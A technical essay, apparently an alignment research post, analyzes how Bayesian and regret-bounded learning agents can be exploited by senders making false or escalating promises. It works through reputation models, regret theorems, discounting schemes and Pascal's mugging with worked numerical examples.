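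Promises can also fail for innocent reasons. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) analyses a sender that announces what it will do and may then be unable to do it. One example in the paper is Lincoln Electric, which promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers and then lost the surplus to foreign operations. If the sender always knows what it can do, there is a limit to how often its opponents can doubt it while it keeps its word. If it doesn't, even an honest sender sometimes breaks its word, and the expected number of periods in which opponents doubt it has no upper limit, although the discounted share of these periods becomes small as the sender's knowledge improves.

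Excuses matter less for a learner facing a constant liar. The bound uses p, the probability that the reward will arrive, which already includes the possibility of an honest failure. But excuses do lower p, so each broken promise is less surprising and is weaker evidence against the sender.

### Small kept promises and a large false one

A sender that keeps some of its promises is harder to recognize as unreliable than one that keeps none. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services, and in some situations can then gain by exploiting this credibility.

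The open-minded learner, which resisted a constant liar fairly well, is easy to exploit in this way. After s kept and f broken promises, it believes the sender will keep the next one with probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Ten kept promises raise its trust from 1/2 to 11/12. If those ten were all small and the eleventh is large, the sender has gained the learner's trust in the large promise by delivering only small rewards.

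The trust earned by keeping promises also lasts a long time. A learner with a threshold of 0.1 acts on nine broken promises before it stops complying if the sender has never kept one. If the sender has kept ten, the learner acts on 99, so each kept promise makes it act on nine more broken ones. A sender can therefore keep this learner complying indefinitely by keeping one tiny promise for every nine large ones it breaks. Including the always-lying environment in the prior doesn't protect the learner, because the first kept promise rules out that hypothesis.

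The learner's error is to treat all promises as evidence of a single reliability. Suppose it considers two other hypotheses: the sender is honest, or the sender is a patient cheat who keeps small promises and breaks large ones. Both hypotheses predict that the sender will keep small promises, so each small promise kept leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the odds started at ten to one, they stay at ten to one. The same problem arose with a message that was equally likely whether the promise was true or false, but here the evidence consists of real rewards. The learner can distinguish the two hypotheses only by seeing whether the sender keeps large promises.

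After the sender exploits its trust once, such a learner no longer believes the sender's promises. For the deception to continue, the learner needs a reason to think that the sender's past behavior is no longer relevant. Wolitzky describes models in which opponents remember only the last few periods. The long-lived player behaves well until its opponents remember only good behavior, then exploits them and starts again. He notes that Sobel's model has somewhat similar dynamics. A Bayesian learner with a complete memory may trust the sender again if it believes that the sender has changed.

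Wolitzky also discusses models in which the long-lived player's type occasionally changes at random. Suppose the learner believes that a new sender takes over with probability 1/5 before each promise, and that half of all senders always keep their word while the rest never do. A broken promise proves that the current sender is a liar, but the next promise still has a 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.1 chance of being true. A learner with a threshold of 0.1 would never stop complying.

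### What a correct model of the sender guarantees

*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) shows that if the learner's hypotheses do include the true sender, and the learner knows how likely each signal is under each hypothesis, then the expected posterior probability of the true hypothesis is never lower than its prior probability. The expectation is taken over the signals that occur when that hypothesis is true, weighted by how likely they are.

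In the paper's example, Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to a die being fair and 0.1 to its being loaded so that it shows a five one time in five, with the other faces equally likely. The die is loaded. On a single throw, there is an 80% chance that it doesn't show a five, and Alice's probability that it is loaded falls to 0.096. If it does show a five, that probability rises to 0.118. Her belief will probably move away from the truth, but her posterior probability that the die is loaded averages 0.10064, slightly above the prior.

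To see why this always holds, let ρⱼ be the probability of signal j under the true hypothesis, and λⱼ the probability that the learner gave it overall. Signal j multiplies the probability of the true hypothesis by ρⱼ/λⱼ. Since the signal occurs with probability ρⱼ, the average multiplier is

Σ ρⱼ²/λⱼ = 1 + Σ (ρⱼ − λⱼ)²/λⱼ,

which can't be less than 1. Francetich and Kreps prove a stronger version, which the statistician I. J. Good attributed to Alan Turing, about the logarithm of the posterior. It limits how far astray the learner can go. A true hypothesis with a prior of 1/2, for instance, has at most a 10% chance of being below 0.001 at any given time.

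This guarantee covers the learner's beliefs, not its rewards. When the always-lying environment had a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, its probability rose with every broken promise, so the learner's beliefs never moved away from the truth. The learner still wasted eight million turns, because it started with odds of about a million to one against the truth and each promise was twice as long as the last.

A theory of how senders influence learners also has to account for actions. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (2022), Gan, Majumdar and colleagues study a sender, such as a navigation app with traffic data, that can see something the agent can't. On every turn, the sender gives the agent a signal and the agent chooses an action. The sender's goals may differ from the agent's, but it commits to a rule for choosing its signals and announces the rule at the start, so the agent can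 work out what each signal means.

The sender can compute its best rule efficiently when the agent cares only about the current turn, but even approximating the best rule for a far-sighted agent is intractable (NP-hard). A simpler option is to threaten to stop sending information if the agent ever ignores the sender's advice.

Gan and colleagues give a small example with a discount factor of 1/2. In the first place, one of two actions gives the agent a reward of 1 and the other gives −1, and only the sender knows which is which. Choosing correctly takes the agent to a second place and gives the sender 1. From there, the agent can go back for a reward of 0 or move on to a third place for a reward of 0.1. Moving on gives the sender 10. If the sender always reveals the correct action, a far-sighted agent keeps going back to use that information again, and the sender gets only 4/3. If the sender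 advises the agent to move on and will stop revealing the correct action if it refuses, the agent moves on, and the sender gets 6. The agent's total falls from 4/3 to 1.05.

The agent still does much better than it would without any signals, when it could get at most 0.2. The sender's threat to go silent works in general because, as Gan and colleagues prove, following the advice is worth at least as much to the agent as having no information, even though the agent gives up part of what full information would have brought. An always-lying sender does leave the learner worse off than silence would, so a learner that understood this sender would prefer that it stop.

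Neither result protects the learner from a sender that its class leaves out. A hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero after any evidence, so the guarantee that its probability won't fall on average holds but is useless. If the learner has the right hypothesis but the wrong probabilities for its signals, even that guarantee can fail. Suppose the learner considers a reward and no reward equally likely, and thinks that senders promise a reward 90% of the time when one is coming and 10% of the time when none is. The actual sender always promises one. When no reward is coming, the promise always lowers the learner's probability that none is coming from 0.5 to 0.1, so that probability falls on average.

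The persuasion result depends on the announced rule in the same way. Gan and colleagues assume that the agent knows how the environment works and what the rewards are, which they name as a limitation. The agent also has to be right about the rule behind the signals. If the sender announced one rule and followed another, an agent that never considered that possibility would keep interpreting each signal by the announced rule. It could then do worse than if it had received no signals, while still calculating that it should follow the advice.

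## What regret bounds guarantee, and where they stop

A learner whose class contains the true sender can expect its beliefs to improve, but they may improve too late to save much reward. Regret theorems bound the lost reward directly. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi proves two such theorems that seem to rule out manipulation altogether.

### Two theorems about learnable classes

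Both theorems assume a full-support prior, bounded losses, and a countable hypothesis class. The first applies to any family of policies with one policy for each γ. As γ approaches 1, the family's Bayesian regret goes to zero if and only if its regret goes to zero under every hypothesis in the class.

To prove it in one direction, note that regret is never negative. An environment e with prior weight w(e) adds w(e) times its regret to the average, and no single term can be larger than the whole sum. So

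regret in e ≤ Bayesian regret / w(e).

Since w(e) is a fixed positive number, the left side goes to zero when the Bayesian regret does. For the other direction, we can choose a finite set of environments that holds all but a small fraction of the prior weight. Once γ is close enough to 1, regret is small in all of them. The remaining environments add at most their total prior weight times the largest possible loss.

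By the second theorem, if the class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies have vanishing regret in every member. The proof starts from the definition of a learnable class, which is that some family of policies has vanishing regret in every member. By the first theorem, that family's Bayesian regret vanishes. The Bayes-optimal policies have the lowest Bayesian regret, so theirs vanishes too, and by the first theorem their regret vanishes in every member.

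In the doubling example, the learner spent between 80% and 96% of its discounted life on the worse action, however close γ was to 1. The second theorem rules this out in any environment in a learnable class. But even in such a class, the bound is weak for improbable environments, because it divides the Bayesian regret by the environment's prior weight, w(e). If the always-lying environment has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, the bound allows regret there of about a million times the Bayesian regret.

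### Hutter's self-optimizing policies

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves an older form of the second theorem for a learner that acts for m turns and doesn't discount future reward. Hutter calls a sequence of policies, one for each m, *self-optimizing* if the average reward per turn approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class as m grows. If any such sequence exists, the Bayes-optimal policies form one. The proof uses the same inequality and also gives a rate. If some policies come within Δ(m) of the best total reward in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy comes within Δ(m)/w(e) in environment e.

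Hutter's second version keeps the discounting fixed and compares the reward the learner can expect from turn k onwards with the best possible from there, as k increases. The inequality now divides by the true environment's posterior weight at turn k instead of its prior weight, so the proof requires that posterior weight to stay bounded away from zero. When the true environment produces the observations, the ratio of the prior weight to the posterior weight never rises on average from one turn to the next. With probability 1, a non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite value, so the posterior weight doesn't approach zero. If the true environment is outside the class, its posterior weight is zero from the start and the proof doesn't apply.

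His main example is the class of ergodic Markov environments, in which the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action, and some policy visits every state again and again. For the ageing learner, he requires that the discount weights of successive turns become nearly equal. Weights of 1/k² satisfy this, but the usual γᵏ does not, because its effective horizon never grows, so an old learner has no more time than a young one to make up the reward it loses by experimenting.

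### How the learner complies without contradicting the theorems

In the earlier example of doubling promises, the prior gives weight 2⁻ᵏ to the hypothesis that the k-th promise is the first true one. If the learner's actions no longer affect what it observes once that promise's reward has ended, this class of hypotheses is very easy to learn. Under each hypothesis, a policy that always plays X misses only one reward of fixed length, and any fixed number of turns becomes negligible as γ approaches 1.

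The second theorem implies that the Bayes-optimal policies must learn this class too, and they do. The table gives their regret under hypothesis 12, where the first eleven promises are false and the twelfth, at turn 2,048, is true. It also gives their regret in the always-lying environment for comparison.

| γ | Regret if the 12th promise is the first true one | Regret if the sender always lies |
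|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.9999 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.99999 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 0.999999 | 0.002 | 0.88 |

With γ = 0.999, the learner wastes 2,047 turns on false promises and then refuses the one that would have been kept. A more patient learner wastes the same 2,047 turns, now a small part of its life, and collects the reward. But it also accepts longer promises, so it does about as badly under some later hypothesis as the first learner did under hypothesis 12. The theorem holds each hypothesis fixed while γ approaches 1, but as γ rises, the hypothesis under which the learner does badly is further down the list and has less weight. The always-lying environment is beyond the end of the list, so its column never falls.

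Both theorems cover an always-lying environment to which the prior gives a weight of 2⁻²⁰, but a limit as γ approaches 1 does not bound the loss at a learner's particular γ. A patient enough learner still complies for about four million turns, because it accepts the 22nd promise. The 23rd is borderline, and discounting makes the learner refuse it. Those four million turns are less than 1% of the learner's discounted life if its effective horizon is a billion turns, but a learner with an effective horizon of 1,000 turns still loses 87% of its discounted life.

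Hutter's growing horizon makes the problem worse. Suppose the weights are 1/k², the class again excludes the always-lying environment, and the learner's trust stays at one half. Playing Y from turn n to turn 2n loses about 1/(2n) in weighted reward, while the promised n turns at 10 per turn, starting at turn 2n, have an expected value of about 5/(6n). The expected gain exceeds the loss for every n, so the learner never refuses a promise. It is self-optimizing in every environment in its class, but it plays Y forever in the always-lying environment.

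### Why the true environment is usually missing

Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives several reasons to expect that a learner's hypothesis class will omit the true environment, even though a single missing hypothesis is easy to add once somebody has noticed it. No learner can treat every environment as possible, so its class must leave most of them out. A learner also cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has, a limit Gelb calls *irreflexivity*. This rules out an exact model of any world that contains the learner, and the same difficulty arises when a learner has to predict what it will do after rewriting its own code.

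The problem arises even in a small world if it contains other agents. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob himself. Matolcsi adds that a learner with a perfect model of itself could look up its own next action and do the opposite. Someone who makes promises to a learner is in Omega's position if they work out in advance how the learner will respond to each message.

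Unlimited computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. AIXI's class contains all computable environments, but AIXI is not computable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that its actions are harder to compute than anything in its class, so a history that includes those actions comes from a process outside the class. Leike defends realizability on the grounds that nothing in physics suggests an uncomputable universe, but this defence fails if the universe contains an AIXI.

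Some classes avoid this circularity. A class of policies for a game contains a *grain of truth* if a player that is uncertain which of these policies the others use has a best response that is also in the class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes classes with this property, so that each player's true environment, made up of the game and the other players, is among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter favour a version of AIXI that uses a *reflective oracle* to achieve realizability. A reflective oracle is a device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. They say the serious limitation of this version is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

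According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a Bayesian learner whose prior gives the true environment a positive weight w (a "grain of truth") has a total prediction loss at most proportional to log(1/w). The regret inequality divides by w itself, so a weight of one in a million limits total surprise to about 20 bits but multiplies the bound on lost reward by a million. The bounds differ because a broken promise adds to prediction loss once, while the learner can lose reward on every turn it spends pursuing the promise.

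People disagree about how much it matters in practice if a learner's hypothesis class omits the truth. In the comments on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a reader doubts that a learner needs to be able to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose a learner must work out which of two rules assigns numbers to networks of points. The first gives the size of the largest group in which every point is connected to every other, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no connections. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that can choose the network only needs to ask about n points that are all connected to each other, because the answer is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Another commenter accepts the example but calls it contrived, and finds it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class that is feasible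 to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

The reply seems right about exact descriptions, but a learner often doesn't need an exact description. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, Gelb's learner, which considers only fixed biases, settles on a probability of one half, the best its class allows. Similarly, the hypothesis that the sender breaks 99% of its promises protected the learner almost as well as the hypothesis that it breaks them all. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) warns that Bayesian methods can produce confidently wrong posteriors and unbounded regret when the truth is missing. These failures are not inevitable, because the theorems don't apply in that case and the outcome depends on which neighbouring hypotheses the class contains and how much weight they have.

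### A policy that fails on one pattern

Low regret is also a weaker property than Bayes-optimality. In Matolcsi's simplest example, action Y incurs a loss of 1 and action X incurs none, whatever the observations are. The hypothesis class consists of *bandits*, environments in which each observation depends only on the action just taken. A policy could play Y as long as the observations follow the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, then switch permanently to X at the first deviation.

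If each observation is a fair coin toss, this policy plays Y about twice on average, so its regret is about 2(1 − γ), or 0.002 for γ = 0.999. A bandit that produces a 0 about 73% of the time is slightly worse for the policy, with an average of 2.15 plays of Y, although Matolcsi takes the fair coin to be the worst case. The policy's regret approaches 0 across the whole class as γ approaches 1. In an environment that actually alternates, it plays Y forever.

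The pattern doesn't have to be exact. Another of Matolcsi's policies plays Y as long as 0s and 1s appear in nearly equal numbers and repeated observations are rare, so a little noise in the environment wouldn't protect the learner.

Matolcsi's next, broader class rules out this failure. It contains environments with a finite number of hidden states, in which the learner can always get from any state to any other. The class is learnable, and one of its members produces the alternating sequence, so a policy with low regret throughout the class must handle that sequence. But the policy can still fail on a sequence with a 1 at each position not divisible by a square such as 4 or 9, and a 0 everywhere else. Every member of the class gives long stretches of this sequence a tiny probability. The danger comes from patterns that have a simple cause in the world but are very improbable under every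 hypothesis. Failing on an arbitrary string of bits would be harmless, because the world would hardly ever produce that string.

Under the same construction, a policy could play Y as long as the observations keep repeating some sentence in Morse code, and still have vanishing regret in every bandit environment. It would obey the message without any hypothesis under which obeying earns more reward. A Bayes-optimal learner with the same hypothesis class never does this, because it complies with a promise only if its prior includes such a hypothesis.

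Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, because it is unclear why an algorithm would have this weakness. But the Bayes-optimal policy is usually intractable to compute, and a regret bound is a more realistic guarantee for the algorithms people can run. An algorithm can satisfy such a bound and still blindly obey a rare signal.

### An honest sender and its lying twin

A learner cannot avoid all this by refusing every promise. Suppose two environments send the same message, which promises a gain of 10 per turn for L turns if the learner first plays Y for m turns at a loss of 1 per turn. One environment delivers the gain if the learner complies completely, and the other never does. They are identical until the reward is due, so the learner cannot tell beforehand which one it is in.

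The discounted loss from complying is C = 1 − γᵐ, and the discounted reward is G = 10γᵐ(1 − γᴸ). Refusing gives a regret of 0 in the lying twin and G − C in the honest twin, while complying gives C and 0. A learner that complies with probability q therefore has an expected regret of qC in the lying twin and (1 − q)(G − C) in the honest twin. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at q = 1 − C/G, where both are C(1 − C/G).

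| Length of compliance and of reward | Worst regret if it refuses | Worst regret if it complies | Worst regret of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One effective horizon each | 1.69 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 10 turns each, γ = 0.999 | 0.089 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

When the lengths are one effective horizon each, the best mixture complies 73% of the time, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret. To see why, suppose the environment is honest with probability 27%. Complying and refusing then both have an average regret of 0.46, and giving up halfway is worse than refusing. Every policy therefore averages at least 0.46 over the twins, so its regret is at least 0.46 in one of them. Refusing does worst of all by this standard, because the reward at stake is several times what complying gives up.

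When the lengths are 10 turns, the problem almost disappears, and it disappears completely as γ approaches 1. Even a class that contains a pair of twins for every length is learnable, because Matolcsi proves that a countable class is learnable if every finite part of it is. The proof uses a policy that prepares for the first n environments on the list, with n growing slowly as γ approaches 1. But for every γ the class also contains a pair whose lengths are about one effective horizon, and on that pair no policy can guarantee a regret much below 0.46. So regret eventually becomes small in each environment as γ approaches 1, but no single γ is high enough for all of them.

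### The stove that turns things to gold

In Matolcsi's more vivid version of the long promise, the learner considers the hypothesis that a hot stove will burn it H/2 times, where H is the effective horizon, and then start turning things to gold. The learner can test this only by touching hot stoves for half of its expected lifespan, which makes up about 39% of its discounted life. If the hypothesis is false, the learner suffers all those burns for nothing, but if it is true, refusing the test means missing a great deal of gold.

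Matolcsi excludes this hypothesis because it depends on γ, and learnability makes sense only for environments that stay fixed as γ approaches 1. A stove that turns things to gold after 10,000 burns would be allowed. A learner with an effective horizon of a million turns would spend about 1% of its discounted life finding out. The exclusion makes the theorem work, but it doesn't help any particular learner. If H is 20,000, the allowed hypothesis and the excluded one, which requires H/2 burns, both require 10,000 burns.

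The commenter who defended touching the stove as exploration compares the learner to early chemists, whose foolish-looking experiments led to fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answers that the learner in his original stove story is already past the stage of exploring, though he grants that its behaviour may be unavoidable. The commenter then makes a better point, that a natural learning algorithm occasionally acts on some hypothesis that is still plausible, so it touches the stove only if a plausible hypothesis makes touching it worthwhile. Whether there is such a hypothesis depends on the prior, since one that predicts gold after 10,000 burns is as plausible after 9,999 burns as it was at the start.

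A trap is the limiting case, in which the harm never ends and never becomes negligible, however patient the learner is. Matolcsi's rule of thumb is that a class is learnable if no mistake made over a short period does too much harm under any of its hypotheses. He calls it a big open question what a learner should do when there may be traps. Some classes with traps are still learnable because the learner can safely find out where the traps are, for example by reading a label to learn which bottle holds the poison.

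A false promise that lasts most of the learner's effective horizon is not a trap by this definition, but it harms that learner nearly as much as a trap would. Many learning algorithms act on the most favourable hypothesis they haven't yet ruled out, because if it is wrong, the expected reward soon fails to arrive. This is sensible when testing the hypothesis sacrifices little reward. A learner that treats promises this way accepts each one until its deadline, which is a good policy if the promise lasts ten turns but a poor one if it lasts as long as the learner's horizon.

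### Regret when the environment responds

A learner's regret can also be misleadingly low because of how it is calculated. The regret defined at the start compares the learner with the best policy, taking into account how the environment would have responded to that policy. Much of the literature on *online learning*, where a player chooses actions against an opponent over many rounds, instead uses external regret, which measures how much better the player would have done with other actions if the opponent had behaved the same way.

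Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that external regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts to the player, because it describes an impossible situation in which the opponent responds to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the player's loss with what it would have lost if it had played the alternative from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. The two measures agree in an oblivious environment, which does not react to the player's actions.

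Suppose a sender promises every 20 turns that ten turns of Y will bring ten turns of 0s in place of 1s. The table gives the average regret per turn. External regret is measured against playing X throughout, and policy regret is measured against the best policy for responding to that sender.

| Sender | Learner | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | complies | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest | refuses | 0 | 4.5 |
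| Lying | complies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lying | refuses | 0 | 0 |

External regret is the same whether the sender is honest or not. It is calculated as if the 0s would have come anyway, so each Y counts against the learner and the reward doesn't count in its favor. A learner that minimizes external regret will refuse every promise and appear to make no mistakes, even when the sender is honest and refusing means missing the reward. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether low policy regret implies low external regret. The table shows that it doesn't, because the learner that does best with an honest sender has an external regret of 0.5 on every turn.

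Policy regret is the better measure, but it is much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that for any player there is an opponent that makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The opponent picks an action that the player has some chance of taking first. If the player takes it first, every later round brings a loss of 1. Otherwise, no round brings any loss. External regret is zero in both cases because the player's later actions don't change the loss. The opponent can set this trap because it remembers the first action forever.

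They get a positive result by limiting the opponent's memory to the last m actions before the current one. The player runs an ordinary algorithm but repeats each action it chooses for a batch of many rounds, then gives the algorithm only the batch's average loss. If the batch is much longer than m, most of its rounds show how the opponent treats a player that sticks to that action. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average regret per round goes to zero. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a similar memory limit for opponents that react to the learner's recent policies.

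Batches would work well with the ten-turn offers, because a thousand turns of Y contain 50 of them and the average loss would show clearly whether the sender keeps its promises. With the doubling promises, an honest sender must remember n turns of compliance to decide whether to give the reward at turn 2n. No fixed m covers every promise, so every batch length is eventually too short to show whether the latest promise is true.

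## How the length and size of the promised reward matter

With doubling promises, a learner with γ = 0.999 first refuses at turn 2,048. Its trust is still one half, but the reward is too distant. A larger reward would delay the refusal. The learner accepts the promise at turn n if γⁿ > c/(p·g), so for γ close to 1 the limit on n is about H ln(p·g/c). Multiplying the reward by ten raises that limit by only 2.3 effective horizons. With p = 1/2 and c = 1, the sender would have to offer the following.

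| Promise at turn | Gain per turn needed for the learner to accept |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 5.6 |
| 2,048 | 15.5 |
| 4,096 | 120 |
| 8,192 | 7,250 |
| 16,384 | 26 million |

If rewards have any upper limit, the sender soon has nothing to offer that this learner would accept.

### Horizons that grow with age

That protection comes from geometric discounting, and other kinds of discounting may not provide it. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let the weight of a future reward depend on the learner's age as well as on the delay. They call a discounting rule time-consistent if a plan that is best at one age is still best at every later age, whatever the environment. They prove that this holds exactly when the weights used at different ages are proportional. A time-consistent learner can therefore choose one list of weights at the start and use it for every turn. If the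 weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent rule.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) considers giving turn k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which is close to 1/k². The weights from turn k onwards add up to 1/k, so half of the remaining weight always lies in the next k turns. Hutter finds this attractive because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and he remarks that people aged k years seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

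With weights of 1/k², a learner whose trust stayed at one half accepted every doubling promise and played Y for ever. Hutter's slightly different weights give an exact condition for any cost and gain. Complying with the promise at turn n costs c/(2n), and the reward has an expected value of p·g/(6n), so the learner complies if

p·g > 3c.

The inequality no longer depends on the length n. With p = 1/2, g = 10 and c = 1, the left side is 5 and the right side is 3, so the learner accepts promises of any length.

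The spacing of the promises also matters. For Matolcsi's original tenfold deadlines, the same calculation gives p·g > 18c, so this learner refuses all of those promises. The next table extends the calculation to other weights in Hutter's paper. Its ratios for growing horizons are approximations for long promises, except in the row for 1/(k(k + 1)), which is exact.

| Weight of turn k | Turns that hold half the remaining weight | p·g/c needed, doubling promises | p·g/c needed, tenfold promises |
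|---|---|---|---|
| γᵏ | the same at every age | rises without limit | rises without limit |
| 1/k³ | 0.41k | 5.4 | 132 |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | 3 | 18 |
| 1/k^1.5 | 3k | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | 1.7 | 3.3 |

In the examples, p·g/c is 5. A learner with weights of 1/k³ refuses even the doubling promises, although its horizon grows. A learner with weights of 1/(k ln² k) eventually accepts both the doubling and the tenfold promises.

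When the horizon grows, the learner stops complying only if its beliefs change. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) and g = 10, it needs a trust above 0.3 to accept a promise. The open-minded learner, whose trust falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, refuses the third promise. The learner that starts with a probability of 2⁻²⁰ for the always-lying environment, and gives each of its other hypotheses half the weight of the one before, accepts 20 promises and stops after about a million turns.

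Lattimore and Hutter also describe a learner that knows it will live for m turns and values them all equally. This rule is time-consistent too. The learner accepts the doubling promises whenever m > 2.2n, because enough of the promised reward then falls within its lifetime. If its trust stays at one half, it spends between 45% and 91% of its life on Y.

A learner with time-inconsistent discounting may avoid a false promise by procrastinating. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which can produce this reversal, gives a reward s turns away a weight such as 1/(1 + s). Suppose a standing offer lets the learner make a single payment of 1, at any time, for a reward with an expected value of 5 nine turns later. Paying now is worth −1 + 5/10 = −0.5, but paying six turns from now is worth −1/7 + 5/16 = 0.17, more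 than paying at any other time. The learner always plans to pay in six turns and never does, so it loses nothing if the promise is false but misses the reward if the promise is true.

Lattimore and Hutter give a worse case, in which every offer is true. A learner that looks only two turns ahead can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one turn, or 3/4 if it waits two. On each turn it decides to wait and collect on the next, so it never collects anything.

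### Rewards that never end

So far each promised reward has lasted for a fixed number of turns. Suppose instead that one turn of Y, at a cost of c, brings a gain of g on every later turn. With geometric discounting, the reward is worth g·γ/(1 − γ), which is almost g·H, so the learner pays if its trust is above about

c/(g·H).

For c = 1, g = 10 and γ = 0.999, this threshold is one in 10,000. Giving up 1 at such low trust is reasonable, because a learner that refuses a true promise misses a reward of 10 on every later turn.

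The bound on broken promises becomes very weak at this threshold. If the always-lying environment has a prior weight of w₀, the bound allows about ln(1/w₀)·g·H/c payments. For w₀ = 2⁻²⁰, that is 138,000 payments, or 138 effective horizons. Even a learner that initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender always lies could make 6,900 payments, which take up 99.9% of its discounted life. However, a prior reaches the bound only if it keeps the learner's trust at exactly the threshold, so somebody would have to design it for a particular γ.

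The open-minded prior needs no such tuning. Let hypothesis k be that the payment on turn k brings the permanent reward, with a weight proportional to 1/(k(k + 1)). After k − 1 useless payments, the learner's trust in the next promise is

1 / ((k + 1)(1 + k·w₀/(1 − w₀))).

It keeps paying until this falls below the threshold.

| Prior probability that the sender always lies | Payments, γ = 0.999 | Share of discounted life | Payments, γ = 0.999999 | Share of discounted life |
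|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 9,895 | 99.995% | 2.76 million | 94% |
| 1/100 | 945 | 61% | 31,414 | 3% |
| 1/10 | 294 | 25% | 9,481 | 0.9% |
| 1/2 | 98 | 9% | 3,161 | 0.3% |

This learner acts on at most nine false promises when the reward lasts no longer than the compliance. If the reward is permanent, it may act on thousands, because a permanent reward is worth pursuing even at very low trust. But the number still depends on how steeply the prior falls. If each successive hypothesis has half the weight of the one before, a learner with w₀ = 2⁻²⁰ and γ = 0.999 acts on only 33 false promises.

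For a fixed prior, the share of its life that an agent spends paying goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The class is therefore learnable even though the rewards are permanent. A policy can pay on the first n turns, with n growing as γ approaches 1, but slowly enough that payments take up a vanishing share of its life. This policy collects the reward under any given hypothesis.

The class is not learnable if it also contains the opposite promise, where the same message appears but the permanent reward goes to a learner that does not pay on that turn. The learner chooses once and can never correct a mistake. Whatever its probability of paying, its expected regret as γ approaches 1 is at least g/2 in one of the two environments. This is the same problem as the choice between heaven and hell, and the theorems about learnable classes no longer apply.

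*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses permanent rewards to show that no learner can eventually play optimally in every computable environment. In its first environment, Up earns 1/2 on every turn and Down earns nothing. A learner that comes to play optimally there must at some point stop playing Down in long blocks. For γ = 0.999, a long block is 288 turns, enough to hold a quarter of the remaining discount weight. The second environment is the same, except that if the learner plays another long block after it has stopped, Down earns 1 on every turn from then on. Playing Down continuously would be worth at least 3/4, even counting the unrewarded turns, but the learner never finishes another block and so gets at most 1/2.

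This example has no sender, so nobody is lying. A learner will miss some real rewards if it gives up on long tests, but it will keep losing if it continues them forever and no reward exists.

Whether a compromise is possible depends on how the learner discounts future reward. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), Lattimore and Hutter prove that no learner can play optimally even on average in the long run. Their proof uses blocks of Down from turn t to turn 2t, the same schedule as the doubling promises. With geometric discounting, they construct a learner that does play optimally on average. At turn t, it starts a burst of about ln t random actions with probability 1/t, and otherwise follows the first hypothesis on its list that fits the history. The bursts eventually become longer than its fixed horizon, but they take up a shrinking share of its turns.

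"Eventually" here means after a very long time. Bursts don't reach 100 turns until about turn 10⁴³, and with two possible actions, a burst then has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of matching a required sequence of 100 actions. No computer could run this learner, because finding the first hypothesis that fits is not computable.

### Rewards without an upper limit

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal’s Mugging*, asks what happens if an offer can be any size. A prior based on program length doesn't penalize large numbers as such. In Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. A short program can compute either number. Suppose an offer of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 20 more bits to describe than an offer of 1,000. Its prior probability is then lower by a factor of about a million, but the offer is larger by a factor of about 10²⁹⁸.

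In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger threatens to kill an enormous number of simulated people unless he gets five dollars. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward the next day. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to Pascal. Because he doesn't discount the future and has no upper limit on utility, he hands over the wallet.

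When the mugger first offers money, Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that he will return ten times the wallet's contents, and much less chance that he will return 2,000 times the contents. The mugger avoids this drop in probability by asking, before he names a reward, how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* cites Peter Baumann, who finds it extremely implausible that this probability would not depend on the size of the offer.

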